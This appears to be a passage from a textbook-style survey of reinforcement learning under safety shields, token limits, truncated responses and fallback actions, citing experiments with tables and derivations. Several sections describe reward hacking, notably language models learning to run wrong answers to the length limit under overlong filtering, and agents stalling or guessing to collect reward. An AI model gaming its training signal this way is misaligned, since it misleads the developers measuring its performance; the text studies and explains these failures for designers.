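A shield usually works from a model of the environment's dangers. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking it, assuming the safest possible behaviour from then on. The designers set a threshold, and the shield treats any action whose risk exceeds it as unsafe.

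Shields come in two forms. A pre-shield is a mask that lets the policy choose only from safe actions. If every action is too risky, it leaves the least risky ones. A post-shield lets the policy propose any action and replaces unsafe ones. The replacement can be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action to which the policy assigns the highest value. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, but Pranger and Könighofer warn that replacing actions can bias the learning signal. With either form, the policy no longer needs to learn which actions lead to danger, or to look ahead for it.

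Shields can also help a policy learn the rest of its task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested them on six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its situation. In one of these, a maze with hidden traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it couldn't crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps, so it had successes to learn from at once.

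In another task, the agent had to cross a grid without being caught by patrolling robots. It gained 1,000 points for reaching the goal, lost 1,000 for getting caught, and lost 1 for every step. An agent without a shield learned to stay in a corner the robots couldn't reach, and lost 100 points over the 100 steps of an episode. The best possible score was 991. An agent can get stuck hiding here just as it can get stuck doing nothing in the harvesting game. A shield makes hiding less attractive by removing the risk of getting caught.

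### Switching a shield off

Carr and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the shield during training. They trained agents with REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes. Some agents had a shield throughout, some had none, and others had one for the first 1,000 episodes, after which the researchers either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of safety violations, averaged over the six tasks, with at most one violation possible per episode.

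| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| On throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

After the shield was suddenly switched off, agents had 4,000 more episodes to learn about danger on their own. After training, they still caused about half as many violations as agents that had never had a shield. Withdrawing the shield gradually nearly eliminated violations. Part of this method's advantage during training comes from having the shield on for longer, so the numbers after training are the fairer comparison.

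Carr and colleagues explain that a partly active shield lets the agent experience penalties for unsafe actions while still giving it some protection. That protection might matter a great deal when episodes are dangerous. Suppose an episode contains ten dangerous moments, and at each one the policy would choose a fatal action 20 percent of the time. With the shield off, the policy survives only about 11 percent of episodes ($0.8^{10}$), so good and bad choices earn similar returns. If the shield still works at 90 percent of these moments, a fatal action gets through only 2 percent of the time. The policy then survives about 82 percent of episodes, and the occasional failure stands out from the successes.

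Gradual withdrawal also lets unsafe actions go ahead now and then, as Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee for Q-learning requires of interruptions. This allows some real accidents, 27 per task in these experiments.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) gives a less favourable picture of what agents learn behind a shield. It used a version of the computer game Snake in which two snakes compete to eat apples and can win by cutting each other off. At each crossing, the shield calculated the risk of a collision in the near future and blocked corridors where the risk was too high. The agent learned by deep Q-learning, with rewards of 10 for an apple, 100 for a win, −50 for a tie and −100 for a loss.

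One agent trained without a shield, and another trained with a strict shield that blocked any corridor with a collision risk above 1 percent. Two more agents trained with shields and also received a reward of −100 for every blocked action, even though those actions were never carried out. One of these had the strict shield, and the other had a lenient shield that blocked a corridor only when the risk exceeded 50 percent. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

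| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with charges | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with charges | 741 | 925 |

All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one, but they did worse than it when the shield was removed. The gap of 172 wins between the first two agents is much too large to be due to luck in the games, but it could partly reflect luck in training, since each setting had only one agent. With the shield on, the differences are small enough to be chance.

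In theory, overrides should not affect what Q-learning learns, provided every action is sometimes carried out, but this shield never let a blocked action through. The penalties were meant to supply the missing information, but they recovered less than half of the lost wins. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties are hard for the agent to interpret because they apply to choices that might lead to a collision several steps later, not to the collision itself. The strict shield also gave the same penalty for a 2 percent risk of collision as for a certain one. A shielded snake rarely gets close to a collision, so one mistake without the shield may put it in a position it has never practised.

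### Charging for corrections

Penalties worked better for a drone. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated quadrotor to follow a figure-eight path. The path went slightly beyond the space where the drone was allowed to fly, so a policy that followed it exactly would break the limits. A safety filter predicted the drone's motion and changed the policy's commands as little as possible to keep the drone within those limits.

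The filter's corrections can be large or small, and the charge reflected this. If the policy proposed the command $u$ and the filter carried out $u'$, the reward fell by

$$\alpha\, \lVert u - u' \rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the charge. The table gives the finished policies' returns, without any charges. The maximum is 250.

| Size of the charge, $\alpha$ | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
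|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With small penalties, the policies depended so heavily on the filter that they could hardly follow the path without it. A penalty of 10 removed this dependence on average, and the policy scored only about 3 points below the best result. Individual flights still varied widely without the filter, with a standard deviation of 50, compared with 14 with it. At a penalty of 100, the variation was much smaller, but the policy was more cautious and scored lower.

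The return measures only how closely the drone follows its path. Once the filter was off, all the policies broke the safety limits, although those trained with larger penalties did so less often. The penalties therefore taught the policies to fly without the filter, but not safely, which is why Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise keeping it on.

Two differences between the snake and the drone may explain why penalties helped one more than the other. The drone's penalty grew with the size of the correction, so the policy could reduce it step by step, while the snake's was all or nothing. The drone's policy also received the penalty for a command it had just proposed and the filter had changed, whereas the snake received penalties for every blocked corridor at a crossing, including ones it might never have chosen.

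### The case for keeping the shield

In all these experiments, the shield hurts the policy only after someone removes it. If the shield stays on, one can argue that the policy should train with it, because the two will be used together. On this view, the snake's 698 wins without a shield come from a situation that should never occur.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a shield need not limit what the policy can achieve while the shield is on, contrary to a common objection. They call an action safe if it keeps the system among the states from which it can avoid failure forever. Whatever action $a$ the policy proposes in state $s$, a perfect filter $\phi$ executes a safe action $\phi(s,a)$. If $a$ is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged, so $\phi(s,a) = a$.

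Let $V^\pi_\phi(s)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ with the filter on, and $V^\pi(s)$ its return without the filter. Then

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\phi}(s) = \max_{\pi\ \text{safe}} V^{\pi}(s).$$

The left side can't be larger, because the actions that the filter lets through always form a safe policy. It can't be smaller either, because a safe policy passes through the filter unchanged and earns the same return. An algorithm that finds the best policy with the filter on has therefore found the best safe behaviour, provided the same filter stays on afterwards. The proof also assumes that every episode starts in a state from which the agent can stay safe and that the environment's rules don't change over time.

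The theorem compares filtered policies only with safe ones, and a policy that takes risks can still earn more. Carr and colleagues found an example in a task where a rover has limited fuel. The shield made the rover turn back to recharge whenever it might run out. When episodes were very short, agents without a shield did better because they gambled on reaching the goal in time.

The theorem also doesn't show that policies that propose safe actions do better than others. In the earlier credit example, where the harness replaced every unsafe action with the safe one, all policies were optimal with the override on. The result is therefore a reason to keep the filter, but not to expect good behaviour without it.

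Perfect filters are also hard to build. The exact method that Oh and colleagues describe works for at most six continuous state variables, but their simulated driving tasks have more than 40, so they used two approximations. One relied on a learned estimate of how safe a state is, and it reduced violations without eliminating them. The other simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and accepted the action only if the car could still stop safely. It allowed no violations in five runs on each of two tasks. With both filters, the final policies earned at least as much reward as policies trained by other methods.

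*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the theorem to two-player games and tested the approach on four-legged robots. Two robots started at opposite ends of a small field, and each tried to reach the other's end first. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Wu and colleagues first trained a safety filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy with the filter on and left it on during matches.

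In simulation, these policies won 76.5 percent of their games against the other methods and avoided violations in 90 percent. The best policy trained without a filter won 56.0 percent. To test whether the filter alone explained the difference, Wu and colleagues added it to policies trained without it. These became safer, by up to 22.4 percentage points, but their win rates changed by at most 7.4 points in either direction. In a second game, in which one robot attacked and the other defended, adding the filter to the best policy trained without it reduced that policy's win rate from 68.1 to 46.0 percent.

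Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter interrupted them often. The drone results also show that adding a filter after training can be as harmful as removing one. A policy trained without the filter earned 222.1 on its own but only 200.2 with it on, less than the policies that had trained with it.

Wu and colleagues also had a real robot play against a person, ten times as attacker and ten times as defender. The robot reached the line in seven attacks and held it in seven defences, while the next best method succeeded in five attacks and six defences. Ten trials in each role are too few to distinguish the two methods. The filtered policies were tested only with the filter on, so it is unclear how much they depended on it.

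### When reliance is a defect

A policy can sensibly rely on a rule if the rule will stay in use and handles something the designers never wanted the policy to learn. The rules of a board game don't change, and software can list the legal moves with little computation. A policy that always receives this list gains little from learning to reproduce it, and the masked agents in µRTS learned faster because they didn't have to learn which actions were valid.

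The same reliance becomes a defect when the policy is deployed without the rule. A simulator may be able to compute which actions are valid because it has access to the full state of the world, while a physical robot has only its sensors. Designers may also want to remove a shield because it is too cautious, or because a policy is easier to verify without one, as Carr and colleagues note. They then need to withdraw the rule before training ends, or train a replacement such as the predicted masks.

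A permanent shield can also miss unsafe actions, and the accident rate then depends on how often the policy proposes them. Suppose a shield fails to stop one in a hundred unsafe proposals. A policy that makes an unsafe proposal in 20 percent of its steps will cause about two accidents per 1,000 steps, while one that does so in 1 percent of steps will cause about one per 10,000. This is a practical concern, since the filter in Wu and colleagues' simulated games still left a violation in one game in ten. Penalizing the policy for each intervention therefore makes sense even when nobody plans to remove the shield, as long as the penalty isn't so large that the policy stops attempting its task.

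A policy can rely on a shield or fallback without being degenerate. The shielded snake won 906 of 1,000 games, so it did the intended task, with help in avoiding collisions. But if a language model produces unreadable text and collects reward from the random moves the harness substitutes, the harness is doing the task. That is a defect even if the harness never changes, because the designers wanted a policy that plays the game.

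The return measured with a rule on doesn't show whether the policy depends on that rule. With the filter on, the drone policy trained with a charge of 1 earned 214.1, and the one trained with a charge of 10 earned 210.7. Without the filter, the first earned 31.2 and the second still earned 210.7. Designers who plan to remove a rule therefore need to test the policy without it, while those who plan to keep it can count how often it intervenes.

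## Time limits, early endings and forced answers

Shields and default actions apply during an episode, while other rules determine when it ends. Ending an episode has a value even if the designers never set one. Training favours stopping when that value is higher than the expected return from continuing, and favours continuing when it is lower, whether or not the extra steps help with the task.

### The value of stopping

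The return counts everything after an episode ends as zero. Q-learning and Sarsa do the same, because the last update has no next state and uses only the final reward. Ending an episode early therefore increases the return if the policy would otherwise earn less than zero from that point on. If every step gives the same reward $c$, an episode of $T$ steps has an undiscounted return of $cT$, so the shortest episode is best when $c$ is negative and the longest is best when $c$ is positive.

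When all episodes have the same length, the constant $c$ makes no difference, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. It matters only when the policy can affect how long an episode lasts.

Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step costs 0.05, and success pays 1. The policy can also end the episode at once and earn 0. If it succeeds with probability $p$, an attempt is worth $p - 0.5$ on average, so quitting is better until the policy succeeds more than half the time. A policy that succeeds 90 percent of the time would earn 0.40, but one that settles on quitting before it becomes skilled never reaches that return. Now suppose each step pays 0.05 instead, and the time limit is 100 steps. Finishing in ten steps earns 1.5 and stalling until the limit earns 5, so even a policy that could always finish in ten steps does better by stalling.

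The same reasoning applies when a harness ends an episode because something has gone wrong. The network-defence game of Kunz and colleagues stops when availability falls too low. If a defender in that game received only a negative reward at each step, it could end its losses by letting the network fail, unless the failure carried a large enough penalty.

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, isolated this bias in two tasks with three states each. The agent can alternate between the first two states until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is +1, so the agent should keep alternating. In EarlyTerm− every reward is −1, so it should end the episode immediately.

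The tasks were used to test algorithms that have no access to the true reward and must infer what to do from human data. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from an expert's, and the programmer converts its output into the policy's reward. Depending on the conversion, the reward can be positive nearly everywhere or negative nearly everywhere. Many implementations also give the terminal state a value of zero.

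Two of the three GAIL implementations matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random choice on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− but failed on EarlyTerm+. These results are averages over 15 runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance variation in training. This kind of bias can also be mistaken for skill. If a walking robot's episode ends when it falls, an algorithm that favours long episodes has an advantage regardless of what it has learned from the expert.

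### Neglect near the end of the horizon

A fixed time limit, or horizon, prevents the policy from shortening or prolonging the episode, but the return still omits whatever happens after the limit. For example, the return can include the costs of maintenance but omit its benefits, which come later.

Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained a policy to manage three simulated bridges for 20 years. Each year it could leave a bridge alone, do minor or major maintenance, or replace it. The bridges shared a budget that refilled every four years. The reward balanced the survival of the bridges against the cost of the work.

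Suppose that in such a task a repair costs 1 and lowers the yearly chance of a failure by 4 percentage points, and a failure costs 10. The repair saves 0.4 on average per remaining year. With three years left it saves 1.2 and is worth doing, but with two years left it saves only 0.8. The policy with the highest return therefore stops making this repair two years before the end, although a real bridge would still have to carry traffic in year 21.

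A safety check over the same 20 years wouldn't detect the neglect, because it would miss a bridge that is neglected in year 19 and fails in year 22. Gross ran such a check with a model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities from a mathematical model. The trained policy had a 3.5 percent chance of violating the safety requirement within the 20 years, and the lowest possible chance was 0 percent. The deterioration rates were artificial, so neither figure describes real bridges.

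Designers can correct the incentive by adding a final penalty based on the condition of the bridges, or by training over a longer period than the one they care about. If the time limit exists only to save computing time, an algorithm that learns values can add its estimate for the last state instead of treating future reward as zero.

### Four ways to treat a truncated response

Language models that reason at length before answering often reach a token limit first. The harness then has a response with no final answer, and it can treat the response in four ways:

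- Score it as wrong.
- Leave it out of the update.
- Subtract a penalty that grows as the response nears the limit.
- Make the model answer on the spot, and score that answer.

Training systems usually punish responses that are cut off at the length limit. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that this adds noise, because a sound line of reasoning may exceed the limit and punishing it can give the model a misleading signal about whether the reasoning was valid. The team therefore left truncated responses out of the update, a practice known as overlong filtering. This raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, from 30 to 36 percent.

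The team also tried a gradual penalty, which it added to the reward for correctness. For a response of $|y|$ tokens, the penalty was

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le 16{,}384 \\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - |y|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480 \\[6pt] -1 & |y| > 20{,}480. \end{cases}$$

A correct answer earned 1, but a correct response of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, earned 0.5. Adding this penalty later in development raised the score from 38 to 41 percent. The team introduced its changes one after another, so each gain may depend on the changes already in place.

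### What leaving out truncated responses rewards

Overlong filtering removes an unfair penalty, but it can create a loophole. Suppose a policy answers 30 percent of questions correctly and 30 percent wrongly, and reaches the length limit on the other 40 percent, so half of its completed responses are right. If it then lets most of its wrong answers run on until they are cut off, well over half of its completed responses will be right, even though it still answers only 30 percent of questions correctly.

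| Right | Wrong | Truncated | Success among completed responses | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 5% | 65% | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 1% | 79% | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The second policy solves no more problems than the first, and the third solves fewer, but the success rate among completed responses rises each time. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) proved in *EasyPPO* that, under simplifying assumptions, training maximises this rate when both of its networks ignore truncated responses.

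They studied proximal policy optimization, or PPO, a policy-gradient method that takes its baseline from a critic. The policy network is called the actor. For a given prompt, let $C$ be the set of responses $\tau$ that finish within the limit, and let $P(C)$ be the probability of finishing. The average reward among completed responses is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \frac{\sum_{\tau \in C} \pi_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)}{P(C)}.$$

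A critic that learns only from completed responses converges to this average, so call it $V_C$. The quotient rule gives the direction that increases it:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \frac{\sum_{\tau \in C} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)}{P(C)} - V_C\, \frac{\nabla_\theta P(C)}{P(C)}.$$

Since $P(C)$ is the sum of the probabilities of the responses in $C$, its gradient is the sum of theirs. The two terms then combine:

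$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \sum_{\tau \in C} \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{P(C)}\, \big(R(\tau) - V_C\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau).$$

The right side is the average update the actor receives when it too learns only from completed responses. Training therefore pushes towards a higher average reward among completed responses, but the update does not favour completing more often.

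A truncated response counts as if it had earned $V_C$, the average of the completed responses. In the first row of the table, completing a response raises the average only if it has more than a 50 percent chance of being right. In the second row, it needs more than an 86 percent chance. This threshold rises as the average improves, so a policy that can predict when it is likely to be wrong gains by completing fewer and fewer responses.

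The proof treats a whole response as a single action and assumes an accurate critic. In practice, PPO updates each token separately, with a prediction at every point in the text, so the identity may not hold. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested the effect by training Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, on 200 open-ended programming problems with partial credit and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

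When both networks ignored truncated responses, the reward among completed responses rose, the share of truncated responses approached 100 percent, and the overall reward stayed low. Truncation also grew and scores fell in the same comparison on mathematics problems. Both results match the derivation, although the curves don't show whether the policy ran to the length limit mainly when its answer would have been wrong.

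### Keeping truncated responses in the baseline

The remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose is to leave truncated responses out of the actor's update but keep them in the critic's training. The baseline is then $V$, the average over all responses, and the expected update becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + (V_C - V)\, \nabla_\theta \log P(C).$$

The second term pushes the policy towards finishing whenever completed responses earn more than average. In the first row of the earlier table, $V_C$ is 0.50 and $V$ is 0.30, so the push has a weight of 0.20.

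GRPO has no critic, but designers face the same choice when they calculate the group average. Suppose that of ten responses to one prompt, three are right, three are wrong and four are truncated. The next table gives the advantages before GRPO divides them by the standard deviation. Its last column gives the total for the six completed responses, and a positive total means that training favours finishing. In the last row, one of the four forced answers is right.

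| Treatment of truncated responses | Right | Wrong | Truncated | Total for completed responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score as wrong | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Leave out of the update only | +0.7 | −0.3 | None | +1.2 |
| Leave out of the update and the average | +0.5 | −0.5 | None | 0 |
| Force an answer | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 or −0.4 | +0.6 |

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, had already tested the first three rows on a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. When they left truncated responses out of both the update and the average, accuracy among completed responses rose, but overall accuracy fell and truncation steadily increased. They called this a form of reward hacking. Leaving truncated responses out of only the update gave results between those of the other two treatments.

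In Zhou and colleagues' programming runs, the actor-only version was the most stable of the three treatments they compared and earned the most reward overall. Unfiltered PPO collapsed repeatedly. But the actor-only run still had a burst of truncation and a drop in reward near step 160, and when they trained three runs this way, two collapsed. On mathematics, the actor-only version did well at first and then collapsed. Its best test score was 60.7 percent, compared with 64.1 percent for unfiltered PPO.

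Keeping truncated responses in the baseline removed the incentive to write overly long responses, but training was still unstable, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the critic. Returns vary much more on some prompts than on others, and the noisiest prompts can dominate the critic's updates. Their full method gives these prompts less weight and splits each batch into smaller pieces to limit the effect of extreme values. With these changes, none of their three programming runs collapsed, nor did their runs on mathematics and search.

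### Why the results on filtering disagree

*DAPO* reports a clear gain from filtering out truncated responses, but He and colleagues found no benefit and scored them as wrong instead. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, tried both approaches at four successive token limits while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Filtering helped clearly at about 8,000 tokens and slightly at 16,000, made almost no difference at 24,000, and hurt at 32,000.

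Scoring a truncated response as wrong encourages the policy to finish within the limit, but it sometimes punishes good reasoning, which makes the training signal noisier. At the start of training with the 8,000-token limit, about 30 percent of the responses that Liu and colleagues sampled were too long, so the signal was very noisy. A longer limit cuts off fewer responses, which reduces the noise and makes the pressure to be concise more useful.

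With a limit of 32,000 tokens, filtering did little harm in mathematics. The model trained without filtering scored 71.4 percent on the 2024 AIME, and the filtered model scored 70.2 percent. Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of such a score at 0.7 points, so the gap could be chance. The gap was larger on a recent set of programming problems, where the unfiltered model scored 48.0 percent and the filtered model 45.1 percent. Doubling the limit at test time raised those scores to 48.7 and 45.7 percent, so the unfiltered model's advantage on these problems wasn't only due to its answers fitting within the limit.

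The two teams disagree even at the same limit of 8,000 tokens, so the limit's length doesn't explain the difference. They started from different models, used different problems, and may also have filtered differently. He and colleagues tested leaving truncated responses out of the loss alone and out of the group average as well, and truncation rose only in the second case. Liu and colleagues describe masking the whole sample, which could mean either.

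In the main run of He and colleagues, about 40 percent of responses were initially cut off at the length limit. Overall accuracy rose over the first 100 steps mainly because fewer responses hit the limit, while accuracy among completed responses fell sharply. The team accepted this because the model kept its accuracy when they later tested it with a 32,000-token limit, while its average response shrank from about 12,500 to 5,400 tokens. They then raised the training limit in stages, and both response length and accuracy increased.

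Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their filtered model. The 8,000-token stage lowered its score on the 2025 AIME from 48.4 to 44.6 percent. But after a further stage at 16,000 tokens it reached 56.7 percent, while a model that had skipped the first stage levelled off at 51.8.

### Training the forced answer

A forced answer gives the harness something to score without punishing the model merely for a long response. Budget forcing, as described in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Tarunokusumo and Cunha, 2025), does this at test time. When a model exceeds its budget, the harness inserts the marker that ends the reasoning and prompts for an answer. The harness can also make a model continue if it stops too soon, by inserting a word such as "Wait".

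A model doesn't always give a final answer when prompted for one. Tarunokusumo and Cunha fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on long reasoning examples, and it sometimes kept correcting itself after the prompt until it ran out of tokens. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with a penalty of 1 for incomplete responses and a bonus for short correct ones. Its responses kept hitting the token limit for about 2,000 steps, and then their average length fell to around 350 tokens.

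*AdaTurn* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made forced answers part of training. Its agent answers questions about detailed images by zooming in on one region after another, with a fixed number of turns. Earlier agents often asked for another close-up on the last turn and so gave no answer. The training of Mini-o3, the main comparison, left such attempts out of the update.

In AdaTurn's training, if the model requests a zoom on its last turn, the harness discards the request. It then starts the model's next passage with a sentence stating that the budget is exhausted and that the model must answer with what it has. This answer receives the reward, and the update covers the whole attempt, including the earlier choices of where to look. The budget, which varied between 4 and 12 turns during training, is also available to the model from the start.

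The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of the two agents, which use base models of the same size. VisualProbe and V* test how well an agent finds small details, and MME-RealWorld covers a wider range of images.

| Test | Mini-o3, 4 turns | AdaTurn, 4 turns | Mini-o3, 32 turns | AdaTurn, 32 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualProbe, hard | 26.5 | 39.0 | 48.0 | 48.1 |
| VisualProbe, medium | 36.7 | 47.6 | 50.4 | 51.0 |
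| VisualProbe, easy | 42.4 | 61.2 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| V* | 79.2 | 85.2 | 88.2 | 86.9 |
| MME-RealWorld | 50.1 | 64.0 | 65.5 | 66.3 |

AdaTurn gained between 6 and 19 points at four turns and did about as well as Mini-o3 at 32. The gains at four turns may come from its practice at answering from incomplete evidence, its training with different budgets that it could see, or the forcing rule it had at test time. Giving Mini-o3 the same rule would show how much of the difference comes from requiring an answer. In the RoboQuest task described earlier, such a rule raised a model's accuracy with no further training.

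An agent that is forced to answer can guess. In one of AdaTurn's failures, the agent had to say which way a person in a plaid shirt was facing. It used up its four turns without finding that person, then answered confidently about someone else. If a wrong answer earns no less than a missing one, the reward does not discourage such guesses.

### What a fixed limit teaches

Training under a single token limit can also affect how a model reasons after the limit is removed. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models on mathematics with GRPO, using limits so low that the original models often ran out of tokens. They then tested the trained models with much higher limits.

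Qwen3.5-4B, trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, beat the original model by 34.8 percentage points on AIME problems at that limit. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, it scored 30.2 points lower than the original and wrote about 5,000 tokens on average, compared with the original's 27,000. All 18 runs, covering three models with two training limits each, showed the same reversal.

The loss was much smaller on tasks that need less extended reasoning. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with an 8,000-token limit scored only 2.2 points lower than the original on graduate-level science questions and 1.0 point lower on programming problems, and its responses were far shorter.

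Zavidnyi and colleagues also compared all four treatments of truncated responses under the 8,000-token limit. The table gives accuracy on 60 AIME problems.

| Treatment in training | Tested with 8,000 tokens | Tested with 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Scored as wrong | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Left out of the update | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Gradual length penalty | 44.2% | 50.0% |
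| Forced answer | 7.0% | 77.2% |

Most of these scores have an uncertainty of about 10 points, and each treatment had only one training run, so the first three treatments are hard to rank. Forced answers clearly had a different effect, since they preserved nearly all of the benefit of long reasoning but eliminated the entire gain within the limit.

Another experiment suggests why. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained the original model to imitate its own successful responses. Training on short responses that had ended naturally did no harm, and accuracy with 64,000 tokens was 83.0 percent. They also cut off longer reasoning at 4,096 tokens, forced an answer, and kept the responses where the answer was correct. Training on those responses reduced accuracy to 40.4 percent.

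Forced answers thus caused the damage in imitation but prevented it in reinforcement learning, probably because the model learns to produce the stop itself only in imitation, where the inserted stop is part of the text it learns to reproduce. In reinforcement learning, the harness inserts the stop, so the model never has to stop by itself and can go on reasoning as before.

Zavidnyi and colleagues removed the final answer of the model trained at 4,000 tokens and made it continue after "Wait", up to four times. It used about 2,600 more tokens, but its AIME accuracy at 64,000 tokens didn't change, so the trained models hadn't merely learned to stop early. These experiments kept the token limit fixed throughout training, but He and colleagues and Liu and colleagues raised theirs in stages and saw accuracy rise again. A short limit may do lasting harm only if it is the last one the model trains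 under.

### A closed loophole or a crutch

Forcing an answer closes the loophole that overlong filtering can open. The harness scores every response, so a policy can't avoid being scored on a wrong answer by exceeding the length limit. But forcing an answer also weakens the incentive to finish within the limit. If the policy's own answer would be right with probability $q$ and the forced answer with probability $f$, finishing earns more reward only when $q$ exceeds $f$. When the two are about equal, training does little to push the policy toward finishing or running to the limit.

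This resembles the earlier example of an agent that waits for a scripted answer, except that the policy itself produces the forced answer. That answer improves as the policy gathers more evidence, so the agent may be doing useful work while it waits. An agent that studies an image for four turns and answers when the harness forces an answer has done the intended task. A high score on forced answers alone doesn't distinguish it from an agent that wastes its turns and guesses.

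Liang and colleagues report scores only for the complete system, so their results don't show how much AdaTurn relies on the forcing prompt. Testing the same model at the same turn limit with and without the prompt would measure this. If its score at four turns stayed about the same without the prompt, the agent would have learned to plan for its budget. A drop to Mini-o3's level or below would mean that the agent was still requesting another close-up on its last turn and relying on the harness to stop it.

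The 7.0 percent in the table of Zavidnyi and colleagues is the closest available evidence. They evaluated every treatment the same way, apparently without forced answers. The model trained with forced answers did no better at the 8,000-token limit than the original model, which had no further training and ran out of tokens on 95 percent of its AIME responses. A model that had learned to finish within the limit should therefore have scored much higher. The trained model may have become better at answering from unfinished reasoning, but testing that would require the forcing prompt.

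AdaTurn might depend less on its prompt because it is given its budget in advance, while the mathematics model was not. If the prompt will stay in place after training, depending on it is no worse than depending on a permanent shield. Otherwise, designers can penalize each forced answer, as they can other overrides, and finishing earns more reward than being forced to answer once the penalty exceeds $f - q$. Too large a penalty would again punish long reasoning and give the policy a reason to stop early on the problems that need the most thought.

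## Fallbacks the policy may choose

A harness can force a fallback on a policy, or the policy can choose one itself. A model can reply that it doesn't know the answer, hand the task to a person or another model, undo its changes to a database, or retreat to a safe place. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds a token to a language model's vocabulary. When the model produces it, the response ends at once, and the software refuses the question or passes it on. The model earns a fixed reward for ending this way, so it can collect reward without attempting the task.

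### Why designers reward giving up

When a policy is rewarded only for success, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting failure. If success earns 1, a guess that is right 1 percent of the time earns 0.01 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Most public tests of language models create the same incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the most influential ones and found only one, WildBench, that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

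Instructions alone did little to change this in models from 2025. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain, and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models almost never abstained, even as the penalty rose from 1 to 100, and their expected scores quickly fell below what they would have earned by always abstaining. This is a reason to train models to use the fallback instead of only describing it in the prompt.

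Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, use a reward with three outcomes:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{success} \\ c & \text{fallback} \\ 0 & \text{error} \end{cases} \qquad 0 < c < 1.$$

An attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ earns an average reward of $p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$, and the fallback always earns $c$. The policy should therefore attempt the task only when $p$ exceeds $c$. With $c = 0.8$, it should answer only if it has more than an 80 percent chance of being right.

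Other teams give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. The expected reward for an attempt is then $p - \lambda(1-p)$, which is positive when $p$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Adding $\lambda$ to all three rewards and dividing by $1+\lambda$ gives the first scheme with $c = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so the two are equivalent. A penalty of 1, which *TIAR* (2026) analyses, puts the threshold at 0.5, and a penalty of 4 raises it to 0.8.

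### How a beginner stops practising

The threshold rule treats the chance of success as fixed, but training is supposed to raise it. Suppose a policy attempts the task with probability $a$, and its attempts succeed with probability $h$. Its average reward is

$$J = ah + (1-a)c.$$

Let one parameter, $u$, set the log-odds of attempting and another, $v$, the log-odds of succeeding. The gradients are

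$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial u} = a(1-a)(h-c), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial v} = a\,h(1-h).$$

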